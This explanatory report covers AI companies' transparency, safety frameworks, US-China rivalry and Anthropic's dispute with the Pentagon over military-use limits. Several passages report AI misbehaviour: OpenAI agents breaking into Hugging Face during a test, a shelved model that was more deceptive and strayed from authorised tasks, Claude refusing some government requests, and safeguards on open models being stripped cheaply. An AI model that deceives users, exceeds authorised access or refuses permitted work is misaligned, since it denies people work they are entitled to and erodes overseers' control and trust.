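American companies did not all become more secretive, as would be expected if rivalry with China were the main reason for secrecy. IBM's transparency score rose to 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta's halved. The largest fall, 37 points, was at the French company Mistral. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask harder questions than individual chatbot users do.

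Fear of misuse doesn't explain the pattern of disclosure well either. Ten of the 13 companies revealed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models, and only IBM and Writer, a company that makes AI for businesses, disclosed how much their models cost to build. Publishing a training run's electricity bill would not help anyone make a weapon. Yet eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, even though they would have had a stronger security reason to withhold that information.

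Commercial and legal interests fit the evidence better. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Good capability scores attract customers, whereas publishing known risks could help someone sue the company. Companies also have reason to hide their training data because authors and publishers are suing them over copyright. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Secrecy about computing is harder to interpret because it hides a company's methods from both American competitors, such as Google, and Chinese ones, such as Alibaba.

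### How far open models trail closed ones

In *The State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ranked the leading models as of 1 September 2026. The top four were closed and the next four had open weights. The report cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that open models lagged closed ones by about four months on average.

Mozilla's own estimate, 4.4 months, uses the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they could handle tasks

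2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When the best closed model could do a 12-hour task, the best open one could do a task of about seven hours. Open models were also improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so the lag at any moment may be longer or shorter than the average. These estimates compare models the public can use, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies keep for themselves or share only with trusted partners.

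Open weights also don't guarantee much disclosure. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. On the transparency index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, compared with 35 for developers of closed models. A Swiss public consortium disclosed more, releasing the weights, data and training code for a national model it trained on public supercomputers, although the model is not among the strongest.

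Profit can explain why companies that are behind their competitors give away their model weights. A free model attracts users and outside developers, and the company loses fewer sales if few customers would have paid for it. China's government has its own reasons to encourage open releases, since its cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

### Open weights as influence and as a threat

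Washington wants American open models to spread for much the same reason. The AI Action Plan says that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world could adopt them as standards. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans have also asked the president to back cheap American models. Mozilla notes that officials in Washington debated banning open weights in the weeks before September 2026 and decided against it.

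The chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on 20 November that treats the use of Chinese open models as a security risk. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted".

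In the report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compare these models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI models may be harder to find than the equipment was, because a programmer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

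The comparison is weaker on dependence. A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026 after a decision in Washington. The company would still depend on China for newer versions. The chairmen point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

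The chairmen's argument about misuse is more serious. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public only five months earlier. Zhipu is a Chinese company under US export restrictions, and the developer competes with it and may gain from alarm about Chinese models. The US government's standards institute has rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far in cybersecurity, but that compares it only with other open models. The chairmen add that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

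People can strip the safeguards from American open models too, so releasing another powerful one would make the problem of misuse worse. Yet the chairmen's first group of recommendations has the heading "Build the American Alternative". That recommendation makes more sense as a response to rivalry than to misuse, and in this case rivalry is a reason for America to release more weights while discouraging the use of China's.

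### Research between the two countries

Counts of papers with authors in both the United States and China show whether their scientists still work together. The 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index found that the two countries produced more joint AI papers than any other pair. The number of these papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period.

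That slowdown came before the chip controls and ChatGPT. The pandemic had closed borders, and the US Justice Department was investigating academics with ties to China under a programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. Either could have discouraged joint work. Profit is a less likely cause, because universities produce much of this research and seldom sell AI models.

Collaboration has not collapsed since then. The magazine WIRED examined papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found authors from both American and Chinese institutions on 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The number rose slightly, while the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. A Chinese student at an American university counts as American, so these figures would not show whether rivalry was keeping such students from coming. They also reveal little about frontier models, because the companies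 that train them don't publish their most valuable methods.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews with staff and a large amount of internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. In return, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

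METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was taking out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

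"Other AI developers" includes OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, so profit and rivalry with China would lead to the same redactions. A company worried about safety might make them too, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could help every developer move faster. But that argument would justify keeping almost any valuable method secret. Anthropic could make its motive clearer by showing the full evidence to people who can't use it to build models, such as congressional staff bound to confidentiality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regrets that it redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

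Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right, so other experts might have helped. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Outsiders have to judge that disagreement without much of the evidence, though they know far more than they would if Anthropic had refused METR access.

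Companies may keep more of their best models to themselves in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and four expected public release. The transparency index scores flagship models that are on the market, so it would not cover internal ones.

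### Weaknesses reported to Washington first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers do not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to switch to them by the middle of 2027.

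Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic's competitors and the United States' rival were the same in July as in December. The main difference was that criminals could have used the later findings against real systems, so fear of misuse is the best explanation for the secrecy.

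The secrecy makes the findings harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right problem. The public has neither code nor a proof for the December findings, and has to take the word of the two companies and the US government, which mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement.

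Nationality mattered more in determining who learned of the weaknesses first. A bank in Brazil may rely on the same cryptography as one in New York, but the US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did. The NSA, which is part of that government, could have used them for spying until other countries switched to newer standards. There is no public evidence that it did. On 2 December it publicly called for an immediate move to those standards, which would also stop its own spies from using the weaknesses.

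Outsiders don't know how long officials had the information before then, because the companies are withholding the dates. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish their methods once most of the internet has switched, they will have delayed publication rather than refused it, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2 model.

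## Company safety frameworks compared over time

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much to reveal about the weaknesses they found in cryptography. A safety framework should settle harder decisions in advance. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

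Companies often revise their safety frameworks, so anyone can see which promises they dropped and how they justified it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the longest records.

### How Anthropic's exception became its rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments in an extreme emergency, for example if a "rogue state" was building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was likely.

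The second version, of 15 October 2024, kept the commitment but widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any other leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

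Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The current version lists what the company plans to do whatever others do in one column, and what the whole industry ought to do in another. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures, because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its earlier promise before competition had forced it to.

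An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises in relation to competitors. These promises depend on whether models are "highly capable", meaning they cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
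| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Race models predict the most danger in that case, but Anthropic has no duty to delay. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the decision needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of its directors. This requirement makes it harder to use that justification casually.

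### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the trial version and narrowed the framework to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other company policies.

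*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said in the 2025 revision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

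Those conditions make the clause stricter than the headlines suggested, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for covering the risk that a model inside the company might act against its developer's wishes. It also criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

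The clause came three months after DeepSeek released R1, so OpenAI may have had Chinese developers in mind, though the wording would apply equally to an American company. By November 2026, someone could have argued that Zhipu's newest open-weight model had met the condition, because it was reportedly good at cyberattacks and its safeguards could be removed. OpenAI was tightening its requirements at the time.

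Google DeepMind tied its safety framework to other companies' behaviour before OpenAI did. It lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first dated 17 May 2024. In the second, dated 4 February 2025, it warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind still acknowledges that its security measures are fully beneficial only if the industry adopts them widely.

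A company can believe that factual claim about security and still keep its own safeguards. The 2025 warning was more troubling because it allowed Google DeepMind to use weaker safeguards if others did.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework went in the opposite direction from OpenAI's revision. Announced in September 2025, it expanded the risks the framework covers, including by adding harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Two American companies with the same Chinese rivals therefore made opposite decisions about a similar danger within six months, which rivalry between nations can't easily explain.

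### The reasons companies gave

| Revision | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months, not every three | Better evidence: frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Following the framework may depend on others | Rival firms |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model | Rival firms |
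| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders or those working for a state | Better evidence: a narrower view of the threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | Better evidence |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the unconditional promise to pause | Rival firms and weak regulation |

None of these revisions names a rival nation as the reason. The closest is the mention of a rogue state in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which predates most of the talk of a race in company documents. "Rival firms" could include Chinese ones, though, and a company that sells worldwide may prefer not to name China in its safety rules.

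Dario Amodei is more open in his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026). He evidently believes both pressures exist, but the policy mentions only competition between companies.

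Treating AI as a race between nations may also have weakened Anthropic's promise indirectly, by making it less likely that a law would hold every company to the same standard. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it noted that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that policymakers now put competitiveness and growth first. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to be free of a burdensome commitment.

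The security rules are a better test of whether companies fear a rival state, because such a state would try to steal their models. Before May 2025, Anthropic's standard for its most capable models excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced) from the threats it had to protect against. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and other sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger, a model helping people make weapons, came from large numbers of users getting round the model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model.

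Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The argument about weapons makes sense, but the timing suggests Anthropic also wanted a standard it could meet by the release date.

Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect models that can automate AI research at roughly level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale, which means stopping routine operations by the most capable spy agencies. In its own plan, the company promises ambitious security research but not that level of protection. In April 2026 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised its standard for misuse risks to slightly above RAND's level 2. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the new standard covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and the framework relies too much on the company's own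 judgment. Both companies' commitments are modest if they see their models as national secrets.

However, a change in a policy's wording does not show that the company's conduct has changed. Anthropic (2026) admitted in 2024, under its strict early policy, that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, even though it had dropped its promise to pause less than two months earlier.

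### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

METR's list is an independent check on the first promise. It includes twelve companies, and the commitments had 20 signatories, so at least eight signatories had not published a framework that METR counted. Among the others, Google DeepMind (2025) cited the Seoul commitments when it released the second version of its framework, six days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline.

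The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is harder to check, because each company chooses its own limits and usually does its own tests. The wording of Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. The company says it will admit when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", but it leaves open the possibility of continuing because other developers pose similar risks. The promise companies made in Seoul has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that it has not yet released a model it considers intolerably risky. METR's review supports that for the July models, but it covered only one risk at one company and did not assess compliance with the Seoul commitments.

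Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. The review won't assess whether those procedures kept people safe.

Some of these promises now have legal counterparts. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and the EU has its own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet these requirements, and Anthropic also addresses California's law in separate documents. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document, where they are easier to revise.

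### A threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this version of the filing with two earlier ones. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

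The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace more than doubles a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing behind a model grows 9-fold in a normal year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

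Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line by July was a close question. METR calculated that figures in the company's private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against the threshold of 2. In the same example, that would mean

9^1.97 ≈ 76

instead of 81. Despite METR's doubts, most of the relevant researchers there and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

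Anthropic had also clarified or revised the definition twice that year. Since July, the threshold does not count as met if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. This correction is reasonable, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. But the company adjusted its own test a week before the date on which METR thinks the company may have failed it.

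Anthropic's announcement is evidence against the view that companies will always find a reason to stay just below their thresholds. Anthropic had a forecast and a number close to 2, and it could have waited to announce. But its incentives were mixed. Saying that research is accelerating may impress investors, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons not to hide a risk it knows about. Readers can't judge the forecast because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

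Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all its critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and publish its findings subject to outside review. It would have to delay only in the situations described in the appendix, and it would struggle to show that OpenAI is far from having a similar model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Share prices move for many reasons, but this rise does not support the idea that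 investors always punish caution.

Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. The difference is a fair measure of how much more restriction a company will accept when its competitors have to accept it too.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI slowed down as well. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber risk. Eleven days later, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.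 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and the Astra tests as the reasons.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. The rewrite followed the breach, which suggests that it was motivated by fear of misuse and loss of control.

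On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

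The shelving is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned product after a safety test, and it happened while executives and politicians were still talking about a race with China. But it may not have cost OpenAI much. Few businesses would pay for a model that deceives them, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was also short of computing capacity, so it had less to lose by holding back a new model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily.

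However, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A broken promise or a realistic one?

Anthropic broke its 2023 promise in the ordinary sense. A promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, and competitors were always likely to make it so. People had also relied on the company's reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

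In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would not keep is worse than none, because governments and the public might rely on it. If Anthropic would never have stopped alone while others kept going, the 2026 wording is more honest. Lawmakers can also see from it the limits of voluntary promises.

But the defence relies on the idea that one company's restraint achieves little, while Amodei's "race to the top" relies on the idea that competitors copy good examples. Both can be true if competitors copy cheap precautions and ignore expensive ones. They may publish risk reports too, since that costs little, but Anthropic has more reason to doubt that they would copy a six-month pause, which could cost billions.

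A promise that depends on competitors can make a company more or less careful, which also affects how useful the promise is. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, and game theory suggests that such promises can help when everyone thinks the danger is high and can see what the others are doing. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless. If every company had such a clause, a single careless developer could give all the others permission to relax, and each would judge for itself how careless that developer had been.

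OpenAI now seems to want a way out of this problem. In September, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal for common rules. In it, OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

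Until such rules exist, a realistic framework could keep the pause as the default but allow exceptions in response to competitors. Before relaxing any requirement, the company would have to show an outside evaluator that a named rival had released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The public would then also learn whether the rival was Chinese or American.

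## Company limits on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's safety framework governs which models it trains and releases, and its *usage policy*, which customers accept, governs what they may do with those models. Limits on military use test a company's public-good goals because a company that keeps them can lose a very large customer. OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their limits between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic refused to give up its last two in February 2026, and the US government declared the company a risk to national security.

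### From "the business of war" to the defence of democracies

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", in a passage reprinted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Maven continued without Google, and Palantir now supplies the system.

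On 4 February 2025 Google deleted those exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The revised policy still prohibited developing weapons and harming people but allowed other military work, such as cyber defence. That December OpenAI agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril improve its anti-drone systems, and Altman linked the deal to democratic values.

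Meta's licence for its Llama models also barred military use. On 4 November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, argued that America and other democracies would be better off if American open models beat Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes despite the ban.

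All three companies had talked of benefiting people everywhere. They now argued that strong democracies would benefit people, an argument that makes arming a democracy a public-good goal. Rivalry is a plausible cause of the change, since Meta and Google revised their rules within three months of each other, around the time of the US election and the release of DeepSeek's R1. But the Pentagon was also becoming a better customer, and in mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google also had a commercial reason to drop its exclusions, because its competitors were already working with the military.

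### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company let military users use Claude for purposes it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose and attack a target without a person deciding.

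Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

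Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an engineering judgement that could change as models improved. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers, for example, and a model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate this, so requiring uses to be "lawful" offered too little protection.

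### An ultimatum with two threats

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei in person. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had not raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits.

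The California court found these threats inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. But the two can make sense together if a government sees a model as a strategic supply that it must either control or replace. European governments, for example, found Russian gas both essential and unreliable.

Anthropic also published its new safety framework on 24 February, the same day it refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI. The framework removed an expensive commitment, the company's unconditional promise to pause its own research. There is no public evidence that the two decisions were connected.

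Amodei publicly rejected the demand on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". He thus justified a limit on military work by appealing to democracy, which Google, OpenAI and Meta had cited as a reason to work with the military.

### Four measures and the law behind them

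President Trump responded on social media more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth soon afterwards. The formal documents followed days later.

| Measure | What it ordered | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Agencies broke the law by carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful. The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
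| Designation under section 3252 of the defence code, 3 March | Anthropic may not supply national security systems | Unlawful |
| Exclusion under section 4713 of the procurement code, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's information systems | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The district court in California decided the first three on 27 August. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review the fourth, and it did so on 25 September.

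Hegseth's post went much further than the law. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon under the section 3252 designation. The lawyers said contractors could even use it to write software for a national security system under a general licence. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and a contractor reading it in February had good reason to take it literally.

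More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the $100 million that the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year. The government was therefore pressuring Anthropic over a public-good limit mainly by threatening its other business.

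### Why two courts disagreed

The courts reached different conclusions partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, but Section 4713 refers to "any person", according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Under Section 4713, officials therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The courts also interpreted the same events differently.

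The courts disagreed about the officials' motive. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that they were punishing Anthropic for criticising them. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, had written in a risk memorandum that the danger grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

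The appeals court and Lin also disagreed about whether Claude was dependable. The appeals court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what Claude would do. Lin examined similar incidents and found little evidence that Claude was undependable. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

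The government's explanation changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so government lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same. She also found that Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the person negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

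That email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But the appeals court's concern about dependability does not depend on sabotage, because a model trained to follow a set of values might refuse an order in circumstances that neither its maker nor the army foresaw. That risk is a reason to test any model carefully, though, including those of Anthropic's competitors, most of which also refuse some requests.

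The third disagreement was about notice. Lin held that officials should have let Anthropic respond before they acted. In August the Washington appeals court found that officials should have given the same chance to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that they had labelled a Chinese military company, but it left the label in place while they reconsidered. A month later the court ruled that prompt notice afterwards was enough for Anthropic. Section 4713 lets officials delay notice for urgent national security reasons, which probably explains why Anthropic got less protection than Hesai.

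### War as a reason for deference

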